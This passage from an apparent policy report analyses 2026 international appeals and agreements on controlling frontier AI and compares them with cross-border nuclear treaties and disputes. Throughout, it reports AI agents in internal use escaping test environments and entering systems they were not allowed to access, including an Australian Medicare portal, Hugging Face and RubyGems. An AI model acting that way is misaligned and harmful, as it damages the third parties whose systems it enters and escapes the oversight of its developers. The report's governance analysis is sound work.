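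The leaders asked companies for "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" goes well beyond the encouragement at Bletchley, but the leaders did not call on any legislature to impose the tests. Under a literal reading of the request, a company could comply by writing a protocol that bound only itself, which is close to what companies had already promised at Seoul. Støre probably meant more than that, since he said that controlling the risk required political action. The leaders also did not specify who would choose the evaluators, so an American company could hire an American firm and give no foreign government any access.

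People in the industry commonly use "pre-deployment" to mean before a model's release. The agents behind the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions were in internal use, so a company could fully comply with a pre-release testing rule and still cause either intrusion, unless the rule also applied before internal deployment. The leaders did not say that it should, although those intrusions were among the events that prompted the appeal.

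The request to governments would help exposed states more directly. The leaders wanted common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access for countries in every region to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". A government like Kenya's, which cannot test a frontier model itself, needs test results from a source it can trust. Had such a reporting system existed in June 2026, Australia might have heard about the Medicare intrusion sooner, though OpenAI would still have had to report it first.

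The leaders' most ambitious idea was an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they asked UN members only to "explore" creating it. Convening states is also much less than stopping a project. Even to convene states, the institution would need reports on models in internal use, because a model may cross a threshold inside a laboratory months before release.

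Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, acknowledged the limits of an appeal. When an interviewer asked what it would change, he replied that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He gave exposure as the reason for asking, but he spoke of what Norway could do and did not claim that it was entitled to anything.

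Counts of the signatories differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The launch list has two leaders from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, for a total of 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries and the Commission. The extra country may be a new signatory, or the count may include Finland twice. The organisers left the appeal open to other leaders, so the launch figure is a minimum.

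The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Together they have about half a billion people, or some 6% of the world's population.

### The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed a common text. About 50 people took part, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also joined, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

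Governments published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and most early press reports would have used these figures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine of each. It includes the original six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

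In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, which is a substantive difference, though Ottawa may simply have published an earlier draft. Including the word commits the signatories to little, because they created no means of verification.

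On testing, they retreated somewhat from the Call. Developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one institute test its models could argue that it was already keeping this promise. Elsewhere, all the signatories committed more firmly to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". They did not specify which authorities are competent. If the phrase means the government of the country where a model is developed, OpenAI would answer only to the US government. If it includes the governments of countries where people use the model, Norway could set standards for products sold in Norway, though hardly for an experiment in California.

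The declaration improves on the Call by covering models before release, including the kind that entered the Medicare portal. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". But they set no conditions under which they would have to use these mechanisms, and a company can only use them once it notices that a model needs to be stopped. Stanciuc notes that the developers adopted no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak.

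The passage on incident reports covers a wide range of incidents but creates only weak obligations. The signatories want governments to exchange timely information with companies and with each other about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signals of serious harm. This would include near misses, such as the escapes from a test environment that OpenAI saw in late May. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline, and no company promised to inform the government of a country whose systems its agent had entered.

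Two smaller commitments could give exposed states information without a developer's cooperation. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, with a shared public repository that non-signatories could also use. The governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, including employees. An engineer in San Francisco could in principle report a danger through a French or Norwegian channel, but neither government could protect that engineer from dismissal or a lawsuit in the United States.

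The wording on liability is the most directly relevant to people abroad. The governments recognised the need for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "to protect the interests of those affected, including where harm crosses borders". No earlier text in this series links cross-border harm to legal responsibility. But the same sentence also includes the aim of giving AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development", so it serves defendants as well as victims. A law that capped damages at a low figure would also provide that certainty.

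No signatory's laws govern OpenAI or Anthropic at home. A signatory could let its own courts hear claims about damage on its territory, but if the company kept its assets in the United States, victims who won might need an American court to enforce the judgment before they could collect the money.

### The texts compared

The following table shows who signed the main texts and to whom they addressed them.

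| Text | Signed | Did not sign | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU, including the United States and China | No government present | Governments and developers |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States | China | Governments |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and most other Chinese developers | The companies that signed |
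| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | Governments |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Neither leading state stayed out | Governments |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Companies, governments, UN members |
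| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta, Germany, Australia | The governments and companies that signed |

Their requests and promises differ as follows.

| Text | Disclosure | Pre-release testing | Evaluator access | Incident reports | Verification | International body | Cross-border liability | Internal use | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
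| Bletchley | Encouraged | Testing, at no set stage | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration | Between institutes | No | No | Between institutes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Company commitments | Safety frameworks | Yes | As appropriate | No | No | No | No | Some checks during training | Yes, at limits each company sets |
| Paris 2025 | No specific request | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
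| New Delhi | No specific request | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Call | Yes | "Mandatory" | "Sufficient" | Yes, shared | Through a possible new body | To explore | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Paris 2026 | Capabilities, limits and known risks | Not specified | Where appropriate | Recognised as valuable | Named, with no mechanism | No, but perhaps a mechanism for incidents | Laws should clarify it | Means of shutdown | Ability only |

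Governments' requests have moved from voluntary disclosure towards compulsory testing and verification, though they were weaker for a long stretch of 2025 and early 2026 and softened somewhat in November. The events of the summer are the obvious reason for the jump in September, since the leaders cited them. Membership probably mattered too, because a text that the United States and China will both sign can hardly ask much of their companies. Without either country, the leaders behind the Call could ask for more, but no signatory could order an American or Chinese laboratory to comply. When OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November, the signatories gained promises from two companies that could carry them out, but the wording on testing became softer. An American absence is not enough to produce strong demands, however. The United States did not sign the Paris statement of 2025, which still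 demanded little because the summit's organisers wanted to talk about other things.

No group of governments in the table asked for a halt. More than sixty civil society organisations and experts did, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Stubb named slowing development down as one of three options, alongside competing and cooperating, and said he preferred to cooperate.

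### The middle powers that stayed out

Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call in September, as Stanciuc reported. South Korea and Brazil are also absent from the launch list. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. A government that hopes to mediate between the leading states and everyone else has some reason not to sign one side's demands in advance. Britain would also risk more than most countries by signing, because the companies could end its AI Security Institute's access to their models.

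Britain, France and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories credit the Call with laying groundwork for cooperation. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance. Britain, France and Japan were evidently willing to make requests of foreign developers, at least when the developers were present.

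Fifteen of the Call's 20 countries are not on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, including Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Australia's absence is the most surprising, because it had the best documented complaint and OpenAI was signing. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts from the start. Sierra Leone, whose foreign minister had spoken forcefully in 2025, signed only the Paris Declaration.

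India, South Korea and Brazil appear on neither list. India and Brazil had signed at Bletchley, and South Korea hosted the summit that followed. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because a government may have heard about a text too late or disliked one phrase in it. Still, without India and Brazil, these requests are harder to present as the demand of most people who live with the risk, and easier for a leading state to turn down. The American government saw no need for global controls, while China was open to oversight through the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

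### A right or a request

At Bletchley, governments "encourage" developers to be transparent; in the Call, they "call for" tests and reports; and in Paris, they "recognize the need" for clearer laws. They do not claim in any of these texts that exposure to risk gives a country a right, that a developer or its government owes that country anything, or that refusing their requests would be a wrong.

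The Paris Declaration says that the risks of frontier models are "inherently global", that "we all have a role" in protecting our societies, and that no one can manage the risks alone. Under the no-harm rule, the same premises would make the state where the danger begins responsible for preventing it. The signatories instead share the responsibility among everybody, so Sierra Leone becomes a partner in managing the risk from OpenAI's models, although it has no means of doing so.

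The phrase about harm that "crosses borders" is the best evidence for the opposite reading. In it, the governments accept that people abroad have interests the law should protect, which supports the idea that foreigners have moral standing. But the governments promise to protect those interests through their own laws and do not say that the people affected may demand anything. The Call also insists that companies must develop AI "in line with international law", which includes the no-harm rule if that rule covers frontier AI. However, the Call does not name the rule, and a leading state could agree with the sentence while denying that any such duty exists.

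Governments have practical reasons to prefer a request to a legal claim. An appeal that accused the United States of breaking the law would have attracted fewer signatures, and OpenAI would have been very unlikely to sign a declaration that made legal claims against it. Some of the governments might also dislike the principle that exposure alone entitles a state to oversee a foreign industry. Norway, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates all export fossil fuels that contribute to harm in other countries, and low-lying islands could use the same principle against them.

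Requesting voluntary cooperation has legal drawbacks. Such a request is poor evidence that governments accept a customary duty covering AI. Neither of the 2026 texts would establish a legal dispute of the kind the Marshall Islands failed to prove, because the signatories did not address a legal complaint to the United States or China.

None of the governments gave up a claim by making polite requests, and any of them could still make one in writing. If one did, the Bletchley Declaration might be more useful than the stronger texts that followed. Both leading states signed it and accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", so neither could easily argue afterward that it had no reason to foresee an accident.

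## How the United States, China and the companies have answered

Two days after the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the United States, China and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the same meeting of the UN Security Council. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Within a week of the Council meeting, the United States had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents and signed a safety accord with six American companies.

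### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency and called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. To justify bringing the subject to a body responsible for international peace, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. This argument concerns misuse and does not obviously cover an agent that escapes its developer. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made a broader case. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that AI's capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global system of AI governance. The session was only a briefing, and either the United States or China could have vetoed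 a binding resolution.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council that developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He spoke after a series of intrusions over the summer. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, in reconstructing July's break-in, counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

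Bengio called for frontier AI licensing, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. The developer's home government would probably have to issue the licence, so it would protect Kenyans only if that government considered harm abroad. Bengio also rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to keep going. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and companies that wanted to slow down could do so. This is a little too simple for a company whose rival will not slow down as well, but any company can keep its own test agents off other people's servers without its rival's agreement.

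Sam Altman proposed the strictest standard of the day. Xinhua reported him saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also wanted common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

Dario Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation. States would agree on narrow prohibitions that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would build systems to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. They would also adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and report incidents "significant to global security", in Xinhua's words. Australia might still not have been told about the Medicare intrusion under that threshold, because the intrusion did little damage.

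Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A trace would probably have shown whether OpenAI's agent hacked the Medicare portal or only followed its links. Publishing the trace might also reveal an unfixed weakness to attackers, so a company would have to give it to the victim first.

No Chinese developer is among the four invited speakers in Xinhua's account, so the companies' proposals at the meeting all came from American firms. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council.

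### The American, Chinese and Russian positions

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, accepted that countries should talk about AI but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He also argued that each country's own representatives should make its laws. This was already the American position before the intrusions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that in September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

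In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, President Trump criticised the UN and multilateralism and declared that "There is no global government", as IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026) reports. He was attacking international institutions in general, so the remark doesn't show which AI agreements he would accept. He made one with China that same week. He has also argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). If he is right, foreigners must rely on existing American law and the companies' promises.

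China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was much friendlier to international governance. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" harm the development of small and medium-sized states. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more representation for developing countries. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address both the risks of AI itself and its misuse. He invited other states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, though joining may annoy the United States.

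Fu returned to the subject in a Council debate on 24 November, saying that China opposed "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). An exposed state could cite this statement if a Chinese AI agent broke into its computers, but Beijing could reply that nobody had used the agent to violate that state's sovereignty.

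China offers exposed states a larger voice in writing global rules but little information about its own companies. In Xinhua's reports of the two speeches, Fu did not offer foreign governments test results or incident reports from Chinese laboratories. At home, China regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. On 14 September, its authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures. Kenya can read that framework but would still not know what a Chinese developer found when testing an unreleased model.

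Russia's delegate, like Kratsios, wanted controls set at the national level, but for a different reason. He said the first step in reducing the risks of AI is to ensure human control over what it does. He added that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Under a consensus rule, any one state could block a common standard, including Russia, which has no frontier developer to regulate. The British foreign secretary took the opposite view to Trump on regulation, arguing that people will get the great benefits of AI only once regulation is in place.

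### The US-China channel for AI incidents

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Both governments promised another exchange, by November according to the White House and in November according to Beijing.

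Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, names the officials who would make or take the call, or obliges either government to use the channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the Chinese statement on the summit as one page long and light on details. Economic officials had discussed more specific steps beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. These were sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The published wording does not promise early warning.

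Even so, the channel could make everyone safer. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message that the agent had escaped, with details of how to block it, could prevent that. It would also spare uninvolved countries the consequences of a clash between nuclear powers.

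But they would not learn about the incident, because the two governments promised to communicate with each other and gave no third state a right to be told. If the channel had existed in June, it would not have covered the Medicare intrusion, because the agent came from the United States and the server was in Australia. Washington may still tell an ally what it learns from Beijing. A promise by both governments to warn any country whose systems are involved would be a small addition and would help exposed states much more. Neither government would have to reveal how its models work.

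### The White House Accord of 29 September

Three days after Xi returned to Beijing, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Basu (2026) was more critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

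One part of the Accord is directly relevant to the year's intrusions. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to protections against unintended access to systems. If those protections work on models in internal use, they will protect servers in Australia as well as in Texas. Exposed states would then benefit from the Accord without being party to it, although they could not tell whether it was working.

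The Accord provides for both internal and outside audits. Outside audits are normal for financial accounts, but a regulator usually sets the rules for those audits and can punish an auditor who ignores them. The Accord is voluntary and gives nobody that power over AI auditors.

No reported term of the Accord gives foreign governments the auditors' findings or a summary of them. The Australian or Kenyan government will learn what the auditors found only if a company or the White House publishes it. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and no report mentions a foreign member.

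The American government has still not published its framework for judging models. In August it declined to release the text it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Fortune, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The secrecy may protect details that would help an attacker, but it means foreign officials cannot tell what an American review of a model covered.

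### What the companies said and what they signed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration in November, but Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. Google, Meta and xAI's owner had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make safety promises to their own government. They may have had legal or commercial reasons to avoid a French text that their government had not signed either. Google, Meta and xAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, so foreigners still have some promises from them.

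For the companies that spoke to the Council and then signed in Paris, it is possible to set their words beside their commitments.

| Company | Proposed to the Council in September | Promised in Paris in November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Companies build no system without strong evidence that it will be safe | The means to shut a model down, with no conditions that require its use |
| OpenAI | Accurate and rapid incident reporting | To "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements |
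| Anthropic | Systems that let states evaluate models and verify commitments | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces | No promise to share them |

The companies can partly defend themselves on the grounds that Altman and Amodei were proposing common rules, and that a company binding itself alone might lose ground to a less careful rival. That defence is reasonable for Altman's standard of proof, which could delay a model for months, but not for incident reports. OpenAI would lose almost nothing to Google by promising to tell any government within three days that an agent had entered that government's computers.

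Phrases like "where appropriate" weaken a promise because they let the company decide when it applies. Suppose Norway asked OpenAI to let Norwegian experts examine a research model before the company gave it internet access. OpenAI could call the examination inappropriate because it would expose trade secrets, or call the request disproportionate to the risk, based on tests Norway had not seen. Either way, it could still claim to have kept its promise. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Seoul commitments has the same effect.

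Some qualification is sensible, because nobody would gain if 190 governments each examined every minor update. The signatories could have kept that flexibility by listing acceptable grounds for refusal and requiring the company to explain each refusal in writing. They could also have let someone other than the company decide, since Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

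### Which requests succeeded

By early December 2026, governments outside the leading states had obtained some of what they asked for, but the US government had obtained much more from the same companies.

| Request | Other governments | The US government |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety information | Granted by companies that signed in Seoul or Paris | The same |
| Testing by outsiders | Britain, by voluntary agreement; others where a company finds it appropriate | Reviews of new models and early access to Anthropic's most capable ones |
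| Incident reports | No duty to report, though China has a channel to Washington | Anthropic's promise of quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and the channel to Beijing |
| Audit results | No reported access | Audits under its own Accord, with a presidential board planned |
| Verification of safety claims | Named in the Paris Declaration, with no mechanism | Its own reviews, under an unpublished framework |
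| A global body to govern AI | Refused by the United States, favoured by China under the UN | Not sought |
| Power to hold back a model | Not requested by any group of governments | Used in June 2026 |

China has an agreement with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, although it signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. The Paris signatories were still discussing whether a new mechanism would help. China could offer information about its own developers in exchange, and could do the United States serious harm after a misunderstanding. Australia had neither kind of leverage, even though an American AI agent had entered its computers.

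The United States has firmly refused global governance and a pause, but it has given no comparable public answer on whether it would tell a foreign government that an American AI agent had broken into that government's systems. At the Council debate on 24 November, António Guterres was still asking for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Kratsios's objection applies to that kind of oversight but not to reports from one government to another, and Washington has already agreed to set up a channel for such reports with Beijing. An exposed state could ask for the same kind of channel without asking the United States to accept any international authority.

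## What neighbours of foreign nuclear plants obtained

If a state asked Washington to report AI incidents to it directly, it would be seeking what neighbours of nuclear plants have had since 1986. Austria, Denmark and Ireland have no nuclear power stations, but each has argued for years with another country over a plant there. Like a frontier AI laboratory, such a plant is lawful and useful, only one government can regulate it, and an accident there could harm people in countries that did not want it. Neighbours of such plants have tried treaties, courts, trade and diplomacy, with very different results.

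### The treaties

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government at first told nobody abroad, and the news came out two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on early notification. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could affect safety in another country. The state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and promptly pass on what it knows about the cause and probable course of the release. The duty covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. Each party also names a contact point available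 at all hours, whereas Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion twelve weeks late, through a mailbox for tips from the public.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident works only if the state where an accident happens admits it. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, in amounts too small to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident and notified nobody. If a dispute under the treaty lasts more than a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of that clause when it joined. A party without nuclear activities that borders a state with a nuclear programme outside the treaty can also ask the IAEA to study how to set up its own radiation monitoring system.

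The Espoo Convention of 1991 applies before anyone builds a plant. Under the amended text in UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), a state planning a project such as a nuclear power station must assess the likely harm abroad and notify affected countries no later than its own public. It must give people in those countries an equivalent chance to comment, and consult their governments on ways to reduce the harm. The consultation may cover alternatives, including not building. If the two governments disagree about whether serious harm is likely, either can ask a commission of inquiry for a non-binding opinion. The state planning the project must then take "due account" of the comments and send its neighbours the decision with reasons. It can still go ahead over their objections, and it may withhold commercial secrets and information that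 affects national security.

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires governments to license and inspect civil plants that are running. A government planning a new site must also consult its neighbours and give them enough information to assess the danger to their own territory. Each party submits a report on its safety measures at least every three years, and the other parties may question it. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish a summary. A party that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, though it may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account. A neighbour that disagrees with its choice can only raise the matter at a meeting, which may embarrass the government but cannot compel it to act.

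Other treaties deal with compensation. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 require a plant's operator to compensate victims without proof of fault. In return, the operator can usually cap its liability, and victims normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. The 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (UK Government, 2025) is meant to increase the money available, and its parties also expected a worldwide liability system to encourage cooperation on safety. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention in 1986 and paid foreign victims nothing for Chernobyl. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from contaminated Welsh hills until 2012 but never brought a claim. Austria has stayed outside the treaties, and its 1999 law lets victims sue a foreign operator in Austrian courts without a cap, although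 they might struggle to collect the money.

### Ireland and Sellafield

Sellafield is a large nuclear site on the English coast, facing Ireland across the Irish Sea. In Oireachtas (2006), the record of the Irish parliament, a minister traces the government's alarm to a fire there in 1957 and an incident in 1983 that contaminated nearby beaches. In December 1986 the lower house voted unanimously to ask Britain to close the site immediately. Britain authorised a new plant there in October 2001 to make MOX, a fuel of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, and Ireland brought two legal cases.

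In one case, Ireland sought passages that Britain had cut from two published reports on the economics of the plant. It relied on the OSPAR Convention, a regional treaty that gives access to information about the marine environment. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, the tribunal found that Ireland had not shown that the missing passages were information of that kind. The Irish minister emphasised that the tribunal had nevertheless recognised a right to environmental information and a right to enforce it. So Ireland established a useful right but did not get the documents. A state negotiating a treaty on AI incidents would need to define carefully what information the treaty covers, because a developer could argue that a test result or a log was a business record.

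In the other case, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Ireland tried to stop the plant. While the two governments were setting up an arbitral tribunal, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for urgent measures, including suspending the plant's authorisation and banning shipments of radioactive material connected with it (*The MOX Plant Case*, 2001). Ireland argued that introducing plutonium would be nearly irreversible, and that precaution required Britain to prove the plant harmless. Britain replied that the pollution risk was "infinitesimally small".

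On 3 December 2001 the judges refused to stop the plant, because they did not consider the matter urgent enough in the short time before the arbitrators could take over. They recorded a British promise that the plant would cause no extra shipments by sea until October 2002. ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) also states that cooperation is a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, and that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information. The judges unanimously ordered the two countries to consult on the risks to the Irish Sea, on monitoring and on preventing pollution, although they had not found that the plant was dangerous.

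The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003) sets out the much more detailed requests Ireland was making by June 2003. Ireland wanted monthly figures for radioactive discharges, full details of reportable accidents, copies of safety reports and the results of security reviews since the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also wanted the MOX plant to discharge no liquid waste. But Ireland's attorney general had accepted that the plant's discharges were "not of a significant magnitude", and the arbitrators refused to limit them. They also made no new order on information, but they found that cooperation had not always been timely or effective and recommended that the governments set up secure arrangements for it.

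The arbitrators did not decide whether Britain had broken the law. They suspended the case because both countries belonged to the EU, whose court might have sole authority over the dispute. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the European Court of Justice ruled that it did have sole authority. It held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to outside arbitrators, and should have consulted the EU's institutions first. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 6 Terminating Proceedings* (2008). By mid-2006 Ireland had spent about €2.6 million on the two cases.

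Ireland did get better information out of it. In December 2004 the two governments signed an agreement on early notification, which European Nuclear Society (2006) describes as a bilateral arrangement under the 1986 treaty. According to a minister in Oireachtas (2008), the wider package gave Ireland direct access to Britain's radiation monitoring system, cooperation on emergency planning, and visits to Sellafield by Irish police and radiation experts. The experts also visited the Wylfa nuclear plant in Wales. The minister said these visits provided knowledge that Ireland could not readily have obtained otherwise.

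A minister has good reason to call an expensive lawsuit worthwhile, and some access existed before it. Oireachtas (2004) records that Irish experts formally visited Sellafield in February 2000, but also that they were concerned that information had become harder to get after September 2001. The agreement therefore probably mattered most because it made access regular, though it did not cover everything. The Irish Times' *Gardai given security tour of Sellafield* reports that Dick Roche, the environment minister, accepted that Britain could not be expected to hand over all its security details because that was "a sovereign issue".

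The MOX plant closed in 2011 for reasons unrelated to Ireland. Cartlidge's *Plutonium Fuel Supplier Shuts Down in Wake of Fukushima Disaster* reports that the plant's only customers were in Japan, where reactors had shut down after the Fukushima accident.

### Austria's disputes with Prague and London

In 1978 Austrians voted not to start up the one nuclear power station they had built. Schärf (2010), in *The Temelín-Judgement of the European Court of Justice*, calls opposition to nuclear power part of Austrian identity. When the Czech Republic started its Temelín plant in October 2000, protesters blocked border crossings. Austria's government had more leverage than the protesters, because the Czechs wanted to join the EU and any existing member could veto their entry.

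In December 2000 the Austrian and Czech heads of government met at Melk, Austria, with the EU enlargement commissioner. They agreed on a hotline, an assessment of the Temelín plant's environmental effects and expert talks on its safety. A further agreement in November 2001 committed the Czech side to specific safety measures, which experts would follow up. Austria then let the EU membership talks go ahead, and the Czech Republic joined in 2004. Austria had the most influence while the Czechs still needed its vote, and used it to obtain safety improvements, but both reactors are still running.

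The province of Upper Austria also tried, through a court in Linz, to close Temelín, which is 60 kilometres over the border according to World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin*. The province claimed that radiation and the risk of an accident were interfering with its use of its farmland. Austrian law lets a landowner stop a nuisance from neighbouring land, but if the nuisance comes from an officially authorised plant, the owner can only seek compensation. Austrian courts had applied this exception only to plants with an Austrian licence, so Temelín seemed to fall outside it.

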